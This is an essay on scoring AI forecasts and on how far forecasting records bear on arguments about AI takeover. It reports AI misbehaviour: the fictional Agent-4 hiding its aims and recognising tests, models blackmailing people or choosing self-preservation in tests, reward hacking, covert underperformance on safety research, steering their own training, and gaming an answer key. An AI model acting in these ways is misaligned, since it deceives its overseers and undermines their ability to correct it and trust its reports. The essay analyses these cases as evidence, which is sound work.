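These results provide little evidence about the concealed stage. The slowdown and race endings share every prediction up to October 2027. If all of those predictions came true to the month, the authors would deserve great credit as forecasters of AI progress, but their score would not be evidence for one ending over the other. The same progress would also fit a third story in which Agent-4 had been loyal all along.

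The pace multiplier doesn't help either. It measures how quickly companies improve their models and earn money, but the AI in the story delays its attack because waiting makes success more certain. One can still apply the multiplier to the date of the attack, and at 65% of the pace, mid-2030 becomes early 2033. A peaceful 2030 would refute the dated story, but it would be much weaker evidence against the idea that a patient AI is still waiting.

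When Lifland wrote in November that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months, someone replied online, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?" Revenue and benchmark scores can't show whether that has happened, but the kind of evidence that exposed Agent-4 would be more useful. Researchers can add noise to a present-day model and see whether it gets better at safety work, or use probes to look for signs of deception. A strange result would be worth investigating, but a normal one would be reassuring only to the extent that the test was likely to detect a problem. A more capable model might also recognize the test, as Agent-4 does with most of the tests it faces.

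## How to compare the records of experts

Whether 70–90% of the predicted pace is a good result for AI 2027 depends on how other forecasters did over the same period. A fair comparison needs forecasters who gave probabilities for the same questions at about the same time, and a rule for scoring those probabilities.

### Two scores

The most common rule for scoring probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and this 1 or 0, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

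The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and lower is again better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.69.

The three forecasters in this table are invented, but the outcomes are real and come from Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

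| Question for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI above $25 billion | Yes ($30.4 billion) | 80% | 95% | "Revenue could surprise people" |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score above 85% | No (80.9%) | 30% | 90% | "Coding will keep improving" |
| Best FrontierMath score above 40% | Yes (40.7%) | 60% | 90% | "Maths remains a challenge" |
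| More than 1% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem | No (about 0.6%) | 20% | 5% | "The public may start to worry" |
| **Brier score** | | 0.08 | 0.21 | None |
| **Logarithmic score** | | 0.33 | 0.63 | None |

Ben was closer than Anna on three of the four questions, but his Brier score is more than twice as bad as hers. Nearly all of it comes from the SWE-bench question, where his 90% forecast added 0.81 before averaging. If he had said 99%, his Brier score would have risen to 0.25 and his logarithmic score to 1.20. Going from 99% to 100% would have hardly changed his Brier score but would have made his logarithmic score infinite.

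The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a chance of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.998 and 1.000, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 13.8.

Carl gave no probabilities, and it is hard to say which outcomes would have contradicted him, so he will probably remember being right about all four. He gets no score, which is different from a score of 0, the best possible.

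Some organizations publish scores on another scale. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* discusses a leaderboard that scores people and AI systems by converting the Brier score to a percentage, so guessing by coin flip earns 50%.

### Why it pays to be honest

Suppose Anna believes that an event has probability *p*, but considers stating some other probability *q*. Her expected Brier score is:

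*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Anna can't change the last term. The term before it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she expects her best score when she states what she really believes. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*, and the logarithmic score is also proper. If she believes 70%, she expects a Brier score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for rounding up to 100%.

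Without the squaring, the score would no longer reward honesty. Suppose Anna believes an event is 70% likely. If the score were the plain difference between probability and outcome, her expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Lower scores are better, so she would benefit from faking certainty. Counting hits and misses is no better, because a forecaster who says 51% gets the same credit as one who says 99%.

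Even a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who want a good average score. If a contest rewards only the winner, a forecaster in a large field may have a better chance of winning by giving more extreme probabilities than they believe.

*Calibration* is a separate check. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration is desirable but not very demanding. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who says 30% for all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says 90% for a quarter of the events and 10% for the rest might be equally well calibrated, but would have a better Brier score, 0.09, because they can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

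Calibration should be measured over narrow ranges of confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz calls Claude Fable 5.2 dramatically underconfident at identifying who wrote a text, because it is right 87% of the time when its confidence is 25% or more. But if its confidence was about 90% for most of those answers, it was almost perfectly calibrated. To judge whether it is underconfident, we would need to see its accuracy on the answers near 25% separately.

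### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts this way. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts were no more accurate than others.

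Some people did forecast consistently well. In a later tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year *superforecasters*. Most of the tournament's questions were about geopolitics, so it was unclear how well the superforecasters' skill would carry over to AI.

### Who forecast AI progress

Tetlock also worked on the best-designed comparison for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel known as LEAP, which has answered roughly monthly surveys since June 2025. It began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many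 worry about AI, made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those invited. Giving them less weight to correct for this barely changed the overall results.

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. According to its *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led four of them, the latest in December 2024. That survey reached over 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences.

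The 2025 AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed, had 421 respondents. Most were recruited through social media and a newsletter, and many were early in their careers. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so this group leaned heavily towards expecting fast progress.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared the records of several of these groups with those of company heads and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company heads had been slightly too optimistic.

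| Quantity and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (LEAP experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest median) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest median) | 80.9% |
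| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

### Benchmarks

Most of these forecasters did worst on FrontierMath. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected a score of 90% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years early. Todd forecast 32% in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of the panel. The AI Digest respondents had already forecast 40% for a date a year earlier than his, and they were almost exactly right.

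The starting figures may explain some of this. The AI Digest survey eventually showed people a score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own tests, while LEAP gave 19%. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the AI Digest survey was under way. Forecasts made before o3 were well below the final result, and those made afterwards were slightly above it. People who answer the same survey on different days may therefore have quite different information.

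On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, LEAP's median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, acknowledged that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. This was a bad miss, but the test had only 15 problems at the hardest level, so 33% meant solving five. A commenter noted that the previous four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. By that count, the new model solved only two problems that no model had solved before.

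The LEAP panel revised its forecasts toward faster AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. Even so, while the survey was still open, METR published a result close to the panel's forecast for the end of 2026.

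An older tournament, from 2022, allows a more direct comparison of experts and superforecasters. That year, 169 of them made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the outcomes of 38 are now known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four questions about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One of these outcomes was an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

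Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or a rule that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. So a forecaster who beats other people may still be no more accurate than the trend rule.

### The Riemann hypothesis

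On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in the proof language Lean certified it within about a day, using several independent checking programs. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey had expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

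This median was 28 years too late, but a median alone isn't enough to score the researchers. Two people can share a median of 2054 while one gives a 10% chance by 2026 and the other gives 0.1%, and their logarithmic scores would be very different. Todd gave a probability that we can score, a 7% chance by December 2027, and called it "woefully off".

LEAP had asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert gave a 20% chance of this happening by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. LEAP's wording clearly covers Alpöge's proof.

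Other forecasting questions cover the Riemann proof less clearly. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the early stages, so this question could stay open for years even though the proof is correct. Another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute behind the prize hasn't decided whether to pay, so a forecast about the prize money could also fail.

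The wording of a survey question can also change the forecasts experts give. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median moved by more than 69 years when the question was about automating all labour instead. The researchers could later cite whichever answer proved more accurate.

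### Money and jobs

AI companies' revenue surprised even the people who expected fast progress. Part of the AI Digest respondents' error came from the survey, which listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year. That total used an old figure for OpenAI, and the correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even with the correct total, many respondents would have guessed too low, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

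This error was the opposite of an earlier one. An analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, found that forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A forecaster who lowered their economic forecasts because of that tournament would have done worse in 2025.

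Expecting fast progress also led some forecasters to make wrong predictions. AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench, and their median forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem was 2%, about three times the actual figure. Some said more than 5%, partly because they expected AI to disrupt the job market within the year. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 will probably turn out too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $131 billion this autumn. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, but few people would say that it was. The 2022 tournament also had forecasters who were too optimistic about green hydrogen, expecting it to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually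 cost $7.50.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and he judges that they were right. This counts against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2026, but it does little to distinguish between the forecasters who agreed. Someone who always predicts that little will change would also have been right about GDP and employment, but wrong about FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis.

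It is too early to judge forecasts of larger effects. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

Todd suggests that when company heads say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Amodei's prediction about code roughly fits this rule, since Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code 14 months later. But Todd came up with the rule after seeing the results, and company heads seldom gave probabilities or resolution criteria. They also see models that nobody else can, so some of their short-range forecasts may be closer to reports of what they already have.

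### Who does the grading

Since 2018, the State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, has ended with predictions for the next 12 months, which it grades a year later. By its own count, 33 of 69 predictions were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

| Credit for a partly right prediction | All 69 predictions | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 20% |
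| Half | 57% | 45% |
| Full | 67% | 70% |

2025 was a terrible year for the predictions if partial hits get no credit, and slightly better than average if they get full credit. The report gives its reasons for each verdict and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, so they can at least decide for themselves how much credit to give.

The larger problem is that the predictions carry no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would mean perfect calibration if the forecaster had given each prediction a 48% chance, but serious overconfidence if they had given each 90%. The report rightly says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because many of its predictions were about unusual events, but we can't choose the right comparison without knowing how unusual they were. Many of the predictions that missed were right about the direction and wrong about the date. In 2023, for example, the report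 predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

An online scorecard grades predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Someone other than Aschenbrenner made the scorecard, but that person chose both the claims and the grades, had substantial help from Claude, and admits wanting people to visit the site. In mid-2026 the scorecard listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. One could report this as three out of eight, or as three out of four by leaving out the predictions that were open or too early to grade.

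The one "wrong" grade depends on how one reads the essay. Aschenbrenner expected openly available models to fall behind and American companies to keep a durable lead through their secret methods. The grader marked this wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. On a narrower reading, that the best models would stay proprietary, he was right, and the score would be four out of four. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice relied on it, and said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models would change the grade, which makes it easier to challenge later.

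### What a good record can hide

Chance has a large effect on short records. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives 70% to each of ten independent events, there is still a 15% chance that five or fewer happen, which makes the expert look overconfident, and a 15% chance that nine or ten happen, which makes them look too cautious. The AI Digest survey had only three usable questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions about one company are too few to support much of a conclusion.

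Longer records may contain less information than they seem to, because one trend can drive all the answers. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. That single judgement affected his forecasts for mathematics, programming and much else. If *n* errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as this number of independent errors:

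*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 between them give about as much evidence as two independent questions. Someone who simply believed in the fast trend could have made 20 impressive correct predictions since 2025, and would make 20 wrong ones if the trend broke.

The AI Digest survey's calibration figures have the same weakness. Respondents could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across all seven questions with such ranges, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer, close to the intended 80%, but the share was 87% for SWE-bench and only 58% for revenue. Everyone faced the same surprise in revenue, so the hundreds of ranges provide at most seven questions' worth of evidence.

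Organizers also choose questions they will be able to settle. Good Judgment complains that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, the leaderboard for people and AI systems, are mostly short-term and based on standard data. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it gains if people doubt that AI can replace them, but the complaint applies to most forecasting records in AI. Questions about benchmark scores are easy to settle, but the scores are weak evidence of whether AI can run a research project.

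One way round this is to ask panellists to predict what the panel will say in future. LEAP did so for its scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, and the average expert gave 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that this isn't the probability of rapid progress, because a panellist who expects rapid progress but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a lower figure. LEAP's team corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

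Money can influence both forecasts and how they are graded. Company heads raise capital on the promise of fast progress, Air Street Capital invests in AI start-ups, and Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund named after his essay. Their forecasts may still be right, but they have a financial reason to publicize their hits, so a record compiled by someone else deserves more trust.

### Checking a claimed record

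When an expert claims to have been right about AI, a reader can check the following:

1. Find the original wording and date, and decide what would have counted as a miss.
2. Look for the expert's other forecasts from the same period, especially any they no longer mention.
3. See whether they gave probabilities. If they didn't, a hit rate says little.
4. Compare the forecasts with other people's answers to the same question and with a continuation of the trend.
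5. Ask how many separate judgements produced the hits.
6. Regrade the doubtful cases the other way and see whether the record still looks good.
7. Find out who did the grading and what they, or the expert, stood to gain.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, when Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right and Marcus was wrong, but one forecast each is not enough to rank them as forecasters. We would also need their other predictions, including those nobody has had a reason to quote.

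## How far a good record supports claims that cannot yet be tested

An expert whose record on AI progress passes these checks deserves some trust when forecasting next year's benchmarks and revenue. Nobody can score forecasts of AI takeover in the same way, so we have to work out which parts of the expert's takeover forecast that record supports.

### The premises of a takeover forecast

Most forecasts of AI takeover depend on four premises:

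1. AI becomes capable enough to take over.
2. Its aims differ from ours in a way that gives it a reason to.
3. It hides this from the people who could stop it.
4. It tries, and it succeeds.

The probability that all four premises are true is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. In this invented example, a reader compares their own figures with those of a forecaster who has an excellent record on AI progress.

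| Premise | Reader | Reader, after adopting the forecaster's first figure | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable enough | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Aims differ | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Hides this | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Succeeds | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| **Takeover** | **4%** | **7%** | **35%** |

If the reader fully trusts the forecaster about capability, their estimate rises from 4% to 7%. Certainty that AI would be capable enough would raise it only to 8%. Most of the gap between 7% and 35% comes from premises that benchmarks and revenue have never tested.

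Good judgement probably carries over a little from one subject to another. But nobody has ever had feedback on forecasts about the aims of a machine that could overpower humanity, whereas people who forecast revenue find out every few months how wrong they were. Suppose the reader would give the second premise an 80% chance if the forecaster has real insight into AI's aims, and 40% otherwise. If the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the forecaster has this insight, the blended figure is 42%. If the forecaster's record on progress doubles that chance to 10%, the blended figure rises only to 44%.

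The product is approximate. It leaves out takeovers that nobody tries to hide, and in AI 2027 the company keeps using Agent-4 even after finding evidence against it. The premises also affect one another. Faster progress leaves less time to correct an AI's aims, so a reader who comes to expect faster progress might reasonably raise the second figure too. Raising it from 40% to 50% would bring the product to 9%.

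People who come fairly close on the first premise can also disagree about the later ones. For *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in November 2026. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would greatly speed up its own development within three years, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that the world needed a plan in either case. But they disagreed about how well much more powerful AIs would treat people and whether the niceness of current AIs was relevant to that.

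### The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is mainly about the second premise. They argue that training an AI with anything like today's methods will give it preferences that are practically impossible to predict and almost certain to conflict with ours. They also argue that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

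In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should also make testable predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The three wrote for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of doing work that will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral.

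The word "functionally" matters because the book's theory could be tested in principle, though not yet. The theory would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and it left everyone alive and well for a century. The complaint is that this decisive test would come too late for anyone to use the result, which is a reasonable objection to a book that expresses so much confidence. Someone who knows enough about training to call a good outcome "vanishingly unlikely" should usually be able to predict something surprising about the models we already have.

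Barnett and colleagues also criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for their record. The two had been writing about AI for many years, but they did not foresee language models, or that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly. When the evidence arrived, they said that it had always been compatible with their theory. Failing to foresee language models was a mistake about how AI would progress, and such predictions, right or wrong, have little bearing on the second premise. Failing to foresee friendly behaviour is more relevant, though how relevant depends on whether friendly behaviour reveals friendly aims.

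The critics also attack the book's main analogy, which compares training to evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate well and produced people who love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like learning in a human brain. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree.

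S.K., a commenter who answered the essay line by line, replies that people who grow up hearing that extramarital sex is wrong don't reliably avoid it. Both examples can be right, because the first is about what people believe and the second is about what they do when tempted. The critics have shown that the evolution analogy is weak evidence for unpredictable aims, but not that fine control during training carries over to situations that training never covered.

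### Misbehaving models as evidence

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they think their theory predicts. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. They say these cases fit the theory that AIs have "alien drives", rather than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice.

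Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are rare, and that they are human rather than alien, since Hitler was a person. S.K. points to stranger cases, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models shared. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, because aligning an AI that had them might be no easier than preventing Germans from embracing Nazism.

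The six cases count against the theory that making AIs nice is easy. But the critics defend a different theory, that training gives AIs mostly human motives and sometimes goes wrong, and the six cases are what we should expect if that is true. The appendix compares the book's theory with its weakest rival, and it explains cases that had already happened. If those cases support the book's theory, a few years without any should have lowered its authors' confidence in it, and it would help to know by how much.

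Even aims that really are alien might not lead to a takeover. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues, against the book, that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If this is right, examples of strange behaviour are not enough to support the second premise, which also needs evidence that the strangeness is of a kind that makes taking over attractive.

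The break-ins of 2026 happened after both the book and the critique, so they are a newer test of the two views. In lectures that November, Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued that training produces models that want high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Yudkowsky's side can say that developers didn't get what they wanted. Barnett and colleagues can say that the models learned what training had rewarded, and they had already named reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model is scored, as one of the most plausible future risks. Both theories gave people reason to expect something like this, but neither side had written down how often it would happen or how serious it would be.

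### The colleague's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's friendly manner is weak evidence of its motives, because its developers "trained [it] over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". The critics think this reasoning would make us suspect anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be plotting to poison everyone. Both motives predict cookies, but nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

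They are right about the colleague, but mainly because poisoners are so rare. Suppose that one colleague in 100 million is a poisoner looking for a chance, that a poisoner has a 50% chance of bringing food on a given day, and that an ordinary colleague has a 1% chance. Bringing cookies then raises the odds that a colleague is a poisoner by a factor of 50, to about 1 in 2 million. We still eat the cookies because long experience of colleagues justifies such a low prior. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could get away with a takeover. The analogy therefore assumes a low prior for dangerous aims, which is what the two sides disagree about.

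The book's point about training is easier to put into numbers. Suppose an AI with safe aims has a 99% chance of behaving in a friendly way after training, and one with dangerous aims has a 95% chance. Seeing friendly behavior then lowers a 10% probability of dangerous aims only to about 9.6%. This defends the book against the claim that friendly chatbots have refuted it, but it gives no reason to start from 10%. Treating the friendliness as a sign of deceit would be a mistake, since it makes dangerous aims slightly less likely.

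Friendly behaviour is better evidence when training doesn't explain it. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no known model could take over or survive without people, so one that attacked now would gain nothing. That is a good answer, but it also means that even years of ordinary use can't confirm that a weak model has dangerous aims.

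More useful evidence comes from how models reason when they think their behaviour will affect their own training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects several recent cases, which it calls "sparks of scheming" rather than actual scheming. Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its training to preserve its values, and GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research. GLM-5.3 wrote that a habit of resisting shutdown must not be reinforced and that dishonest shortcuts could "poison training data".

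In one training task, Fable 5.2 recognized that the published answer was wrong but judged that the answer key would probably reward it. It worked out that an honest answer would score lower, and it sometimes deliberately gave the rewarded answer with an elaborate justification. These cases give some support to the third premise, because they show that models can act strategically towards the people training them. They support the second premise less, because the stated motives were often benign. Those motives could be misleading, but a researcher who suggests this needs a way to test it. Otherwise, the idea of hidden malice will fit every transcript.

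### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why decisive evidence isn't available. Before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, engineers can make mistakes and correct them. Once the AI is that powerful, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test safety methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, "on the first try".

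Barnett and colleagues question whether there is a sharp line between AIs that people can switch off and AIs that can take over the world. Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but people can still observe and correct problems. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI released models, found faults and patched them, and the models became far more obedient.

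A gradual rise gives engineers more practice, but there will be a first time that an AI could take over. How much the practice helps depends on whether they see the faults. People patched the flattery in ChatGPT because users complained about it. S.K. cites the story AI 2027, in which OpenBrain improves its models through several generations and nobody notices that Agent-3 has the wrong aims. The story describes how repeated correction could fail, though it isn't evidence that this will happen. The critics' examples don't rule out such a failure.

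The argument that we get only one try is also not enough to support the book's conclusion. It explains why we might see no clear warning and why a mistake would do so much harm, but it gives no reason to think that the AI's aims will be wrong. S.K. adds that a 20% chance of genocide would be too high even if the other 80% were utopia. That is a fair objection to anyone who wants certainty before acting, but we would still need a reason to put the chance at 20%.

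Part of this dispute can be tested now, because every new model is in some way a first try. Before each release, a developer could forecast how often the model will break rules in real use, and later publish the result. Forecasts that stayed accurate as models became more capable would support the critics, while forecasts that became less accurate with each generation would support the book. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of its models' break-ins, which favours the book, but the company's new monitors are the kind of correction that the critics expect.

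### The Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky argues in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* that the demand for evidence can itself go wrong. In his parable, Bernie Bankman has paid every investor who withdrew money 144% of their stake after two years. His spokesman says that an empiricist should therefore expect the next investors to get 144% too, and that any doubt relies on theories about Bankman's unobservable motives. An epistemologist replies that nobody has observed Bankman's honesty either. Honesty and scheming would both explain the past payments, and predicting future payments from them requires a theory.

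The spokesman then complains that the suspicion is unfalsifiable, because the epistemologist won't say that the scheme will collapse within two years. The epistemologist compares this to finding a coin in the street. The next toss has a 50% chance of refuting the theory that the coin always lands heads, and no toss can refute the theory that it is fair, but that doesn't make the first theory more believable.

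This is correct, so we shouldn't believe a theory just because it is easier to refute. But a theory does gain support when its predictions could have failed and didn't. If we start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coin always lands heads rather than being fair, ten heads in a row raise it to about 51%. Friendly behavior from AIs would be similar evidence that AI is safe only if dangerous AIs were likely to have given themselves away by now, which depends on what a weak AI with dangerous aims would do.

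The parable also supports the book less than it first seems to. We suspect Bankman because people have run such schemes many times, and the epistemologist says explicitly that we must ask which kinds of creature are common in our world. We have no past superintelligences to compare. An investor can also demand an audit of Bankman's accounts, and the nearest equivalent for AI is research on a model's internal computations. The essay therefore makes a good case against relying only on past behaviour, but it leaves open whether AIs are more like Bankman or like an honest fund manager.

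### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Some people who expect disaster reply that their opponents' view is just as unfalsifiable as their own. Suppose Dora expects an AI takeover in 2030 and Nils doesn't, but both expect rapid progress, capable agents and occasional break-ins until then. Everything they see before 2030 is equally probable on either view, so both forecasts are still untested in 2029. If a third person, Otto, thinks progress will stop in 2027 and it doesn't, Dora and Nils will both have been right where he was wrong. Some people who expect disaster see their own history this way. They say they predicted powerful AI when most people dismissed it, and that many of those people now accept powerful AI but call the rest of the prediction unfalsifiable.

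Critics of this reply point out that Jesus's return tomorrow would refute the claim that he will never return, but nothing that happens tomorrow could refute the claim that he will return someday. Defenders answer that anyone who expects a return must give some small probability to its happening tomorrow, so each day without one counts slightly against that expectation. This answer works only if the believer spreads the probability over actual dates. Someone who gives AI takeover a 50% chance over the next ten years, with 5% in each year, should be down to about 41% after three years without one. But if they say only that takeover will happen eventually, they never have to lower their estimate.

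The two sides are partly using different definitions of "falsifiable". In Popper's sense, a claim can be falsifiable while its denial isn't. The defenders ask instead whether an observation could favour one theory over another, which is symmetric because if an observation would favour one theory, its absence would favour the other. Their sense is more useful for deciding what to believe, so "unfalsifiable" isn't a reason to prefer Nils to Dora, and we have to compare their priors and arguments instead.

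The critics' better argument is that people who know how something will end can usually predict part of the way there. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week. The defenders respond that the end is sometimes easier to predict than the path. Nobody knows when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Likewise, you can predict that a chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. But people learned to predict these outcomes by observing a great many atoms and games. There is no similar record for superintelligence, so the defenders need some other well-tested theory to support their prediction.

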